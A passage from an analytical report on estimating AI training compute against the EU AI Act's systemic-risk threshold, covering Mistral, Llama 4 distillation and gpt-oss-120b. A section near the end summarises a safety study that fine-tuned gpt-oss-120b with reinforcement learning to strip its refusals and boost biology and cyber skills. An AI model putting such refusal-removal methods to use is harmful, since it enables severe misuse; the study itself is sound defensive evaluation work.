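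Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, again with low precision. It based the estimate on details of the earlier model, information about the training cluster and imputation from benchmark scores. By February 2025 the estimate had reached the legal press. The public summary of LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cites Epoch AI for the claim that Large 2 had "already crossed this line", but does not mention how uncertain the figure was.

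Large 2's size allows a partial check of Epoch AI's figure. *Pangu Ultra* lists it as a dense model with 123 billion parameters, so it would reach 10^25 FLOP after 13.6 trillion training tokens and Epoch AI's figure after 28 trillion. Dense models from about the same time were trained on far fewer than 28 trillion: 13.2 trillion for Pangu Ultra, 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5-72B. Training Large 2 on those amounts would have taken between 9.7 × 10^24 and 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure therefore looks too high, although the model may well be above the threshold.

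### How imputation works and how far it misses

Imputation relies on the tendency of models with more training compute to score higher on tests. Epoch AI applies it in three steps.

Epoch AI first collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA for the models in question and for others whose training compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute to the models with known compute. The curve is S-shaped because weak models score near the bottom of the scale, strong ones score near the top, and extra compute makes the most difference in between. Epoch AI then finds the point on each curve that matches the score of the model with unknown compute, and reads off the compute at that point. The estimate is the median of the results from all available benchmarks.

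A curve fitted to less efficient models will overestimate the compute used by an efficient model, which needs less to reach the same score. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which gain part of their performance from extra computation when answering.

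To test the method, Epoch AI repeatedly left out a model or model family whose compute was known, fitted the curves to the rest and compared the resulting estimate with the known figure.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
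| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Only two of the models had a true figure between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, and imputation wrongly put both above the threshold. Seven tests are too few to show how often this would happen, but the method is clearly unreliable near the threshold, where accuracy matters most for applying the AI Act.

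Compute estimates based on benchmark scores can be too high for models trained more efficiently. In Huawei's comparison of base models, Qwen2.5-72B scored 58.3 on MMLU-Pro, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 52.8 with almost five times the training compute. A curve through the Llama models' scores on that test would put Qwen2.5-72B above Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Taking the median across benchmarks reduces the effect of one unusual test, but it can't correct for an efficiency gain that raises most of the scores.

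Data quality can produce such a gain. Huawei's team graded text for quality, trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on it, and found that matching the performance reached with high-graded text took 1.6 times as many tokens of low-graded text. One developer could therefore use 1.6 times as much compute as another to train the same model design and get the same scores.

The scores also contain errors. Inflection AI found wrong reference answers or flawed questions in nearly a quarter of the reasoning, mathematics and coding examples in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test. Companies may also run the same test in different ways. Huawei gives Pangu Ultra 97.0 on one reading comprehension test and 61.0 on another, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.3 on the first and 89.0 on the second. Such large differences in opposite directions probably reflect how the tests were run more than how well the models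 read.

An imputed figure must exceed 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to stay above the threshold after an average-sized error. Epoch AI's figures for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, imputed from their scores, are too low at 1.6 × 10^25 each. If the estimate is off by a factor of 5, the upper end of the interval, it must exceed 5 × 10^25, and GPT-4.5 is the only imputed model on the list that does.

### Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold

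In mid-2025, Epoch AI judged that 33 models had reached 10^25 FLOP and named 22 more that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Its estimates for some of the 22 were too uncertain, and it had no estimates for the others but suspected high figures because of the models' rankings and their developers' resources. Epoch AI does not appear to have published a newer count, so the list omits the large models of late 2025 and 2026.

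The total depends on judgement near the threshold. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of 30% could put them below it. They are Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5, Pangu Ultra, Mistral Large, Aramco's Metabrain and GLM-4, from the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Epoch AI rates three of these estimates as high-precision because their inputs are good, but those models could still fall on either side of the threshold. Epoch AI also counts models estimated at exactly 10^25 FLOP.

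Eight of the entries, including o1 and the video generators Sora and Veo 3, have no figure. Meta's video model Movie Gen has a reported compute slightly below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI reasoned that OpenAI and Google had probably used more compute than that for their video models, because they had more computing resources than Meta and their models produced better video. It found no image model that it thought had crossed the threshold.

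Epoch AI's search was more likely to find successful models than poor ones. It covered recent releases from leading developers, the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and models that scored at least as high as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese models the bar was lower, and the search covered those that beat models just under the threshold. It could still miss a poor model that a lesser-known company trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although the law's presumption would apply to that model.

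### Mistral Large 3 and 4: what the developer doesn't disclose

Mistral released Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model, in December 2025. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports in *Fransız yapay zekâ devi sınırları zorluyor* that the model has 41 billion active parameters and that Mistral trained it on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips. With that many active parameters, it would cross the threshold if trained on about 41 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's model card for Large 3 lists every field on the training data as "Undisclosed", and the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* also has no information about the pre-training data.

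Mistral released Large 4 as a preview on 6 October 2026 and published its weights on 29 October. At launch, the company said the model had 49 billion active parameters. *Mistral Large 4*, news.at's Austrian report on the release of the weights, cites a model card that gives about 52 billion, a difference large enough to matter for the model's classification.

| Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP | Total after 33 trillion tokens |
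|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 34.0 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| 52 billion | 32.1 trillion | 1.03 × 10^25 |

The last column uses the amount of data on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. If Mistral used the same amount, whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP would depend on which of the two parameter counts is used. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 4* gives neither the number of training tokens nor the training compute.

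The number of chips gives another rough estimate of Large 4's training compute. According to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, NVIDIA's generation after the H100. Yeniçağ rounds the number to 4,000 and says that training took two months. To reach 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, each of the 3,800 chips would have had to average 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second. DeepSeek's older H800s averaged 3.85 × 10^14 when training V3. At that speed, Large 4's total would be 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and at twice that speed it would be 1.5 × 10^25.

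Blackwell chips have much higher rated speeds than H800s, which suggests that Large 4 is above the threshold. But 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would imply about 50 trillion training tokens, far more than the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. "Two months" is also imprecise and may include work other than pre-training. Large 4 is more likely above the threshold than below it, but the public evidence doesn't establish this.

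Further training could settle whether Mistral Large 4 exceeds the threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that post-training was still under way at the preview, and Mistral promised rapid improvements over the following weeks and months. All compute from this further training counts towards Large 4's total, but the compute used for Large 3 does not, because Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch.

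Mistral does not appear to have said publicly whether any of its models carries systemic risk, and news.at notes that the company's documents do not show how Large 4 is classified. As with Meta, this silence isn't evidence that the company has failed to notify. But Large 3 and Large 4, like V4-Pro, came out too late for the transition period, so if either exceeds the threshold, the stricter duties already apply.

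Large 3 has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, so Mistral would lose an exemption from documentation requirements if the model were placed in the stricter tier. It is doubtful that Large 4 ever qualified for the exemption, because its licence requires a separate commercial agreement from anyone who offers the model to others as a service.

If Large 4 is above the threshold, Mistral could argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' general index at launch, behind at least five Chinese open-weight models. Its cybersecurity results would weaken that argument. It scored 82% on a test of reproducing and patching real software vulnerabilities, which Mistral calls the highest result of any model. Mistral also acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier.

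### Why a provider's figure has more legal weight

An outside estimate, such as Epoch AI's, does not create a duty to notify. If Mistral's records show that Large 2 used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the published estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 doesn't put the model in the stricter tier. A provider whose records show 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP also can't rely on an outside estimate below the threshold.

A provider has the token counts and chip logs, while an outsider often has to guess the most important input. Alibaba's figures for Qwen2.5-72B gave a total of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Someone with only the benchmark scores would have estimated 1.5 × 10^25 and accused the company of missing a deadline.

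Outside estimates can still prompt the Commission to question a provider, or the scientific panel to send an alert. A fine for failing to notify would need better evidence, because a provider could easily challenge a figure that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Without the provider's records, the Commission might find it easier to designate the model based on its abilities, which outsiders can measure.

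Estimates have a more direct legal use for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's one-third test, a company that estimates Large 4's compute at 10^25 FLOP could use up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on modifications before becoming a provider. If it can't estimate the compute, the limit is still 3.3 × 10^24 if Large 4 is a model with systemic risk, but only 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. Training Large 4 on another 320 billion tokens would take about 10^23 FLOP, which falls between the two limits. Unless Mistral discloses the model's compute or status, a company planning such work has to rely on an outside estimate to tell whether it would become a provider.

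## Llama 4 Scout and Maverick: whether a teacher model's computation counts

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate their training compute. Each model's own training took less than half of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But Maverick also learned partly from Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger Meta model, so whether Maverick's total stays below the threshold depends on how much of Behemoth's computation is included.

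Both are mixture-of-experts models that process text and images. Meta's model card, reprinted in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, gives each 17 billion active parameters. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, so the architecture-based estimates are

Scout: 6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (4.0 × 10^13) = 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Maverick: 6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (2.2 × 10^13) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

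Using total parameters instead (109 billion for Scout, 400 billion for Maverick) would wrongly put both above the threshold, the same mistake as with DeepSeek-V3.

The reported chip-hours are consistent with the lower figures. The model card lists 5.0 million H100-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick, so the lower figures imply that the chips ran at 23% and 26% of their 16-bit peak, respectively. For Maverick to reach 10^25 FLOP in its reported hours, its chips would have had to exceed that peak. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning couldn't plausibly have raised Maverick's total to 10^25 FLOP either, because it would have had to generate and then train on about 57 trillion tokens.

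### How Maverick learned from Behemoth

Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total, according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only from the token that comes next in the text (the hard target). In distillation, the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token (the soft target). After "She poured the tea into the", the next token in the text might be "cup", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "mug" was likely and "shoe" was not. Meta trained Maverick on both kinds of target and adjusted their relative weight during training.

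Soft targets take a lot of computation to produce because the teacher has to process the text. A forward pass through Behemoth takes 2 × 288 billion = 576 billion operations per token. Training Maverick on the same token takes 102 billion, less than a fifth as much.

Meta avoided much of this computation through codistillation, in which the student learns from the teacher while the teacher is still training. Behemoth, the teacher, needed a forward pass over each piece of text for its own pre-training, and Meta used the resulting probabilities to train Maverick as well. Meta says this sharing covered "the majority of the training data used in student training". For new data added for the student, Meta ran Behemoth separately.

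Meta's announcement credits Behemoth with improving both Scout and Maverick but describes codistillation only for Maverick. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news article on the release, lists the distillation details as undisclosed. If Behemoth had supplied soft targets for all of Scout's 40 trillion tokens, its forward passes would have taken 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but Meta has published nothing that establishes that it did.

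### Counting Maverick's compute with and without Behemoth

If Behemoth had processed all of Maverick's tokens solely to teach it, the forward passes would have taken

2 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^13) = 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP.

Adding Maverick's own training gives 1.49 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Counting Behemoth's entire training would add far more. Meta says its overall training mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens, and training Behemoth on 30 trillion would take 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

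| Compute counted for Maverick | Total (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pre-training | 2.2 × 10^24 | Below |
| Plus separate Behemoth passes over a tenth of its tokens | 3.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| Plus separate Behemoth passes over half of its tokens | 8.6 × 10^24 | Below |
| Plus Behemoth passes over all of its tokens | 1.49 × 10^25 | Above |
| Plus all of Behemoth's training instead | 5.4 × 10^25 | Above |

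Meta's account of the shared passes therefore affects whether Maverick crosses the threshold. Maverick would cross it only if the teacher passes counted toward it covered about 13.5 trillion tokens, or 61% of its data. If most of the data used shared passes, the separate passes covered less than half, and counting only those gives a total of at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training.

This conclusion relies on Meta's word "majority", which could refer to tokens or to some other measure of the data. Maverick's reported chip-hours are too few to include running Behemoth over all of Maverick's data. At the 390 trillion operations per second that Meta achieved on each chip when training Behemoth, forward passes over 22 trillion tokens would take about 9 million chip-hours, nearly four times the total reported for Maverick. This doesn't prove that Meta shared the passes, because it could have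 recorded the teacher's hours elsewhere.

The figure for all of Behemoth's training is less certain, because Meta does not give a separate token count for Behemoth and was still training it when Maverick came out. Some of that training came too late to help Maverick. But Behemoth needed 5.8 trillion tokens to pass 10^25 FLOP, and sharing passes over most of Maverick's data would have required about twice that many. Maverick would therefore be above the threshold even if the 
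count left out the Behemoth training that came too late to help it.

### The count that the guidelines support

The final guidelines from the European Commission (2025) exempt "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", so Behemoth's full training compute does not count toward Maverick's total. The exemption also seems to cover the shared passes, because they were part of training Behemoth.

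The separate passes didn't train Behemoth, so they probably count like private synthetic data, though Meta could argue that probabilities attached to existing text are not synthetic data. The guidelines so far best support a pre-training total between 2.2 × 10^24 and 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on how much of the data needed separate passes.

The Commission's general rule about compute that contributes to a model's capabilities could support counting the shared passes too, since they improved Maverick as well as Behemoth. But a specific exemption normally prevails over a general rule. The guidelines have no method for dividing a shared pass between two models.

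Some legal advice goes further and counts all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, says that the FLOP used to create the original model must be taken into account for distilled and quantised versions. For quantised models, which store the original weights at lower precision, this is consistent with the rule on reusing weights. For distilled models, it contradicts the exemption unless the student also starts from the teacher's weights.

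Under the exemption, the total depends on when the developer computes the teacher's soft targets. Suppose two developers train identical copies of Maverick using equally good soft targets from identical teachers. One takes all the soft targets from forward passes run during the teacher's training and reports 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The other runs a finished teacher over the same 22 trillion tokens and reports 1.49 × 10^25. Only the second model falls under the presumption of systemic risk, although both have the same abilities.

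The choice of count also affects companies that modify Maverick. Under the one-third test, their limit is about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP if only Maverick's own pre-training counts. If all of Behemoth's passes also counted and Maverick were in the stricter tier, the limit would be about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost seven times as high.

### The dispute over tracking synthetic data

The AI Office consulted on an earlier version of the counting rules in April and May 2025. That draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), required providers to count activities that formed part of a model's training or were "directly feeding into" it. It named synthetic data generation as an example but did not mention distillation. Behemoth's passes fed into Maverick's training continuously, so Meta would have found them harder to exclude under the draft than under the final text.

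*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a response published in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count altogether. It also asked that proprietary platforms count as online repositories, and that platforms and model developers be free to agree which of them is the provider. The document doesn't name its author, but these requests suggest a company that hosts models or a group representing such companies.

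The submission argues that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection with the data in the final training mix. It says developers rarely use a whole generated dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the parts they keep.

The Commission kept the requirement, but its final rule avoids much of this problem. Because discarded samples count, a developer needs to know how much text it generated for the model, not which parts it kept. The rule is still unclear when a developer generates one dataset for several models, because the guidelines don't say whether all the computation used to generate it counts toward each model. Developers also have to distinguish rejected samples, which count, from failed experiments, which don't count if their results are discarded.

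The tracing objection is even weaker for soft targets, because each target belongs to a particular token in the student's training data. Meta could therefore calculate the compute for the separate passes from the number of tokens and Behemoth's size.

The final text differs from the draft in several other ways that matter for models near the threshold.

| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 final text |
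|---|---|---|
| Training a distillation teacher | Not mentioned | Exempt |
| Publicly accessible synthetic data | No exemption | Exempt |
| Data generated by another company | Reasonable estimates allowed | No specific rule |
| Precision | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% presumed valid | Estimate must be accurate within 30% |
| Parameters in the short formula | Those active in each forward pass | Total parameters, for some dense models |

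*EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, describes the final approach as more streamlined. But the draft's formula was clearer for Llama 4, because it explicitly counted only active parameters. The submission had complained that developers have no standard method for measuring training compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also identifies a need for one.

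The draft also had a rule for companies that modify a model below the threshold. Such a company would become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original training and the modification together used more than 10^25 FLOP, and if the company knew the original model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The anonymous submission objected that a very small change to a model just below the threshold could trigger the rule, so developers might avoid minor safety improvements. The final text dropped the rule, which created the notification gap that affects models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

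### Whether a teacher's compute should count

Before Llama 4's release, Pistillo and Villalobos argued in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that distillation could undermine compute thresholds. A developer can use it to train a student model that equals or surpasses its teacher but stays below a threshold it would have had to cross to gain the same abilities without distillation. If the teacher's compute isn't counted, the student's total leaves out some of the compute that produced its abilities.

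Meta's own test results make the concern plausible.

| Test (score in %) | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, base model | 61.6 | 58.2 | 62.9 |
| MATH, base model | 53.5 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, after fine-tuning | 73.4 | 74.3 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, after fine-tuning | 49.0 | 57.2 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, after fine-tuning | 27.7 | 32.8 | 43.4 |

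Maverick beat Llama 3.1 405B on all five benchmarks with about a seventeenth of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train Behemoth. But distillation may explain only part of this. Meta reports "substantial quality improvements" from distillation but gives no scores for a Maverick trained without it. Comparing Maverick with Scout doesn't isolate the effect either, because Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 reached a similar level with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek describes no comparable teacher for its pre-training, although OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

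The main argument against counting a teacher's compute is that it is a poor indicator of what a student can do. A student with 1 billion parameters, trained on 22 trillion tokens, would use only 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for its own training. Counting separate Behemoth passes over all of that data would bring the total to 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, almost as high as Maverick's, even though the student would be far less capable. Counting all of Behemoth's training compute would be even more over-inclusive, because every student of Behemoth would start above the threshold.

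Pistillo and Villalobos instead recommend that regulators account for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model in training. One way to apply this is to multiply the student's own compute by the estimated saving factor. The 1-billion-parameter student would then stay below the threshold even with a tenfold saving. Maverick would cross it if distillation had cut compute by a factor of about 4.5, and Scout would cross it at a factor of about 2.5.

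This method handles small students better than adding the teacher's operations, but it depends on how much training the teacher saved, which nobody has measured for these models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates of such savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. A developer could calculate its teacher's forward passes much more reliably than the training they saved.

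### Behemoth's fate and the restrictions on EU users

Meta does not appear to have released Behemoth. In *Llama 4*, a set of notes on the model family, the researcher Lockwood says that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. Meta had claimed in April 2025 that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* download page still offered Scout and Maverick.

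Training Behemoth almost certainly took more than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the reported speed, Meta's 32,000 chips would have performed that much computation in a little over nine days. But the Act's duties generally begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market. A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it private, and sell a student model below the threshold, and neither model would be subject to the stricter duties.

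Recital 97 of the Act exempts a model used purely internally only if that use is "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and doesn't affect people's rights. A teacher model that supplies most of a commercial model's soft targets might be essential, and therefore not exempt. The developer could reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Meta's teaching took place before the duties began in August 2025, so the question matters more for later teachers.

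The licence for Scout and Maverick does not grant the usual rights to use the models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there, according to the notice that Microsoft reprints. End users of products that contain the models are exempt from the restriction. The restriction fits Meta's earlier decision, reportedly over privacy law, to withhold multimodal models from EU customers, so it is not evidence that Meta was worried about the compute threshold.

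The AI Act may still apply to the models despite the restriction. A company that puts its own model into a product on the EU market also places the model on that market. Meta announced that it had built Llama 4 into its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, so the Act would cover any Llama 4 model used in the EU versions of those services. If Meta first supplied that model in the EU before 2 August 2025, the transition period applies.

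If another company builds Maverick into a product for Europeans, it may be less clear who the provider is. Orrick explains that a developer may avoid being the provider if it clearly excludes distribution in the EU, including inside other companies' products. The company that brings the model to the EU then becomes the provider. Meta's notice expressly leaves end users free to use such products, so Meta would struggle to show that it had clearly excluded such distribution.

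Even if Maverick stays below the threshold, Meta probably can't use the open-source exemptions, which require a licence that lets anyone freely obtain, use, modify and distribute the model. Meta denies those rights to people and companies based in the EU. The anonymous submission, which generally argued for lighter duties, also cited Llama 4's licence as one that doesn't meet the Act's definition of open source.

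## gpt-oss-120b and small reasoning models: counting reinforcement learning

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Anyone can download its weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Like DeepSeek's R1, it is a reasoning model that learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning. Its training compute is probably well below 10^25 FLOP, but OpenAI's published figure seems to cover only pre-training, and reinforcement learning can add a lot to a reasoning model's total.

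### The arithmetic of reinforcement learning

Pre-training uses existing text and takes 6 operations per active parameter for each token. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates the text, which takes a forward pass, or 2 operations per active parameter, for every token of every attempt. Training on an attempt then takes the usual 6. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the resulting total of 8, and adds 2 more if a reference copy of the model also processes each attempt. Developers use such a copy to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

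Many developers train on only some of the model's attempts. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same problem many times, and training favours the attempts that score above the average for that problem. If all the attempts get the same score, the model can't learn from them and the developer may drop them, even though generating them has already used compute.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens. The developer then gives the model 10 million problems, with 100 attempts at each and an average of 20,000 tokens per attempt. The model generates 20 trillion tokens in total, and the developer trains it on a quarter of those tokens.

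| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 50 billion × 25 trillion | 7.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Training on the selected attempts | 6 × 50 billion × 5 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing all the attempts | 2 × 50 billion × 20 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Scoring them with a reward model of the same size | 2 × 50 billion × 20 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

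The model is below the threshold if only the training steps count, but including the attempts puts it above. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data supports counting all the attempts, including rejected ones. The last row applies only if another model does the scoring, and the guidelines don't settle whether the scoring counts.

The lower count also has a legal use. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission defines training compute as the cumulative compute used to train a model when deciding whether that model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. For models outside that tier, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A company that modifies one of these models through reinforcement learning could therefore argue that the compute used to generate attempts does not count toward the one-third test.

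*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into the same three parts (writing attempts, updating the model and running any reward model) and recommends that developers publish the split along with the total. Without the split, an outsider can't tell which total in the table a published figure represents.

Chip-hours are also harder to convert into FLOP for reinforcement learning, because chips run less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is being trained. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pre-training. On those assumptions, applying 40% utilisation to a reinforcement learning run's chip-hours would overstate its compute by a factor of two to eight.

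### What gpt-oss-120b's chip-hours cover

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger model 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. It reports that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, that would allow

(2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

At 40% utilisation the figure is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI's utilisation range for pre-training gives 1.1 to 2.6 × 10^24. OpenAI doesn't say which number format it used for pre-training. 8-bit numbers would double the chips' peak speed, but the chips would still have needed to run at 67% of that peak to reach the threshold, compared with the roughly 20% that DeepSeek achieved with V3.

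OpenAI says only that it trained gpt-oss-120b on "trillions of tokens", which is too vague for the architecture-based estimate. But a total of 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP would imply 97 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. If OpenAI used 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did, the total would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the utilisation 15%. This lower total is plausible because Llama 3.1 8B, which also has few active parameters, had an implied utilisation of 14%.

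The chip-hours appear in the model card's section on pre-training. The next section describes reinforcement learning similar to that used for OpenAI's o3 but gives no hours for it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, describes this training as extensive. If pre-training took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would have had to generate and train on about 170 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning to reach the threshold.

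That figure is somewhat too high because the short formula omits the computation for comparing tokens with each other, which matters more in long chains of reasoning. Based on the published layer sizes, these comparisons add nearly 30% to the computation for a 20,000-token attempt. Including them lowers the requirement to about 130 trillion tokens, which is still implausible.

A larger "teacher" model may also have supplied some of the training data. SemiAnalysis reports that the model card's abstract mentions large-scale distillation, but OpenAI does not name a teacher. The compute used to train the teacher would not count toward gpt-oss-120b's total, but the compute used to generate private training text probably would. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would use 200 billion operations to generate each token, over six times what gpt-oss-120b uses to learn from it. About 35 trillion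 of these tokens would bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the amount of synthetic text in K2-Horizon's pre-training mix. gpt-oss-120b is therefore very likely below the threshold, though OpenAI has not published enough to prove it.

### OpenAI's o-series

OpenAI has published much less about the training of its closed reasoning models. Epoch AI judged in mid-2025 that o1 and o3 were probably above 10^25 FLOP and that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below. It could not estimate their training compute from benchmark scores, because longer reasoning also raises scores, so a curve fitted to non-reasoning models would overestimate the compute.

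Epoch AI reasoned that OpenAI had probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and that the company had enough chips to train at that scale. Under the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle, the base model's pre-training would count towards the totals for o1 and o3. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate would have to be almost four times too high for the base model alone to fall below the threshold, but it is imputed, and errors of that size are possible.

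The judgement on the mini models assumes that they are small, but OpenAI has not disclosed their size. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 56 billion active parameters to reach the threshold in pre-training. gpt-oss-120b has a tenth as many, and it performs close to o4-mini in OpenAI's own tests.

| Test (score in %) | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics, with tools) | 97.9 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
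| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80.1 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, with tools) | 19.0 | 17.7 | 24.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 62.4 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (use of tools) | 67.8 | 65.6 | 70.4 |

gpt-oss-120b was weaker on facts, scoring 16.8% on SimpleQA against 23.4% for o4-mini, a gap OpenAI attributes to the open model's smaller size. These scores don't establish how much compute o4-mini used, but they show a model could reach about its level with far less than 10^25 FLOP. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b also beat the 75.7% that OpenAI had reported for o1 eight months earlier.

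### Testing a maliciously fine-tuned version

Before releasing the weights, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone else could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained one version for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another on cybersecurity challenges.

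Both versions generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which it considers a model able to significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was the most capable open model overall in biology, though on most tests another open model came close. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other open models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them.

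OpenAI evaluated its own model but let three outside reviewers examine the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked most urgent. The stricter tier requires adversarial testing, and OpenAI did it for a model that almost certainly falls below the threshold.

The attacker's training would add very little to a model's compute count. At $2 per chip-hour and 10% utilisation, a million dollars buys about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of the threshold. Training on that scale could remove a model's refusals and improve its skills in a dangerous field without changing its classification.

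### The growing share of reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 took about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3. The share has since grown, but the leading developers do not appear to have published figures. The best evidence comes from Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says the company scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training.

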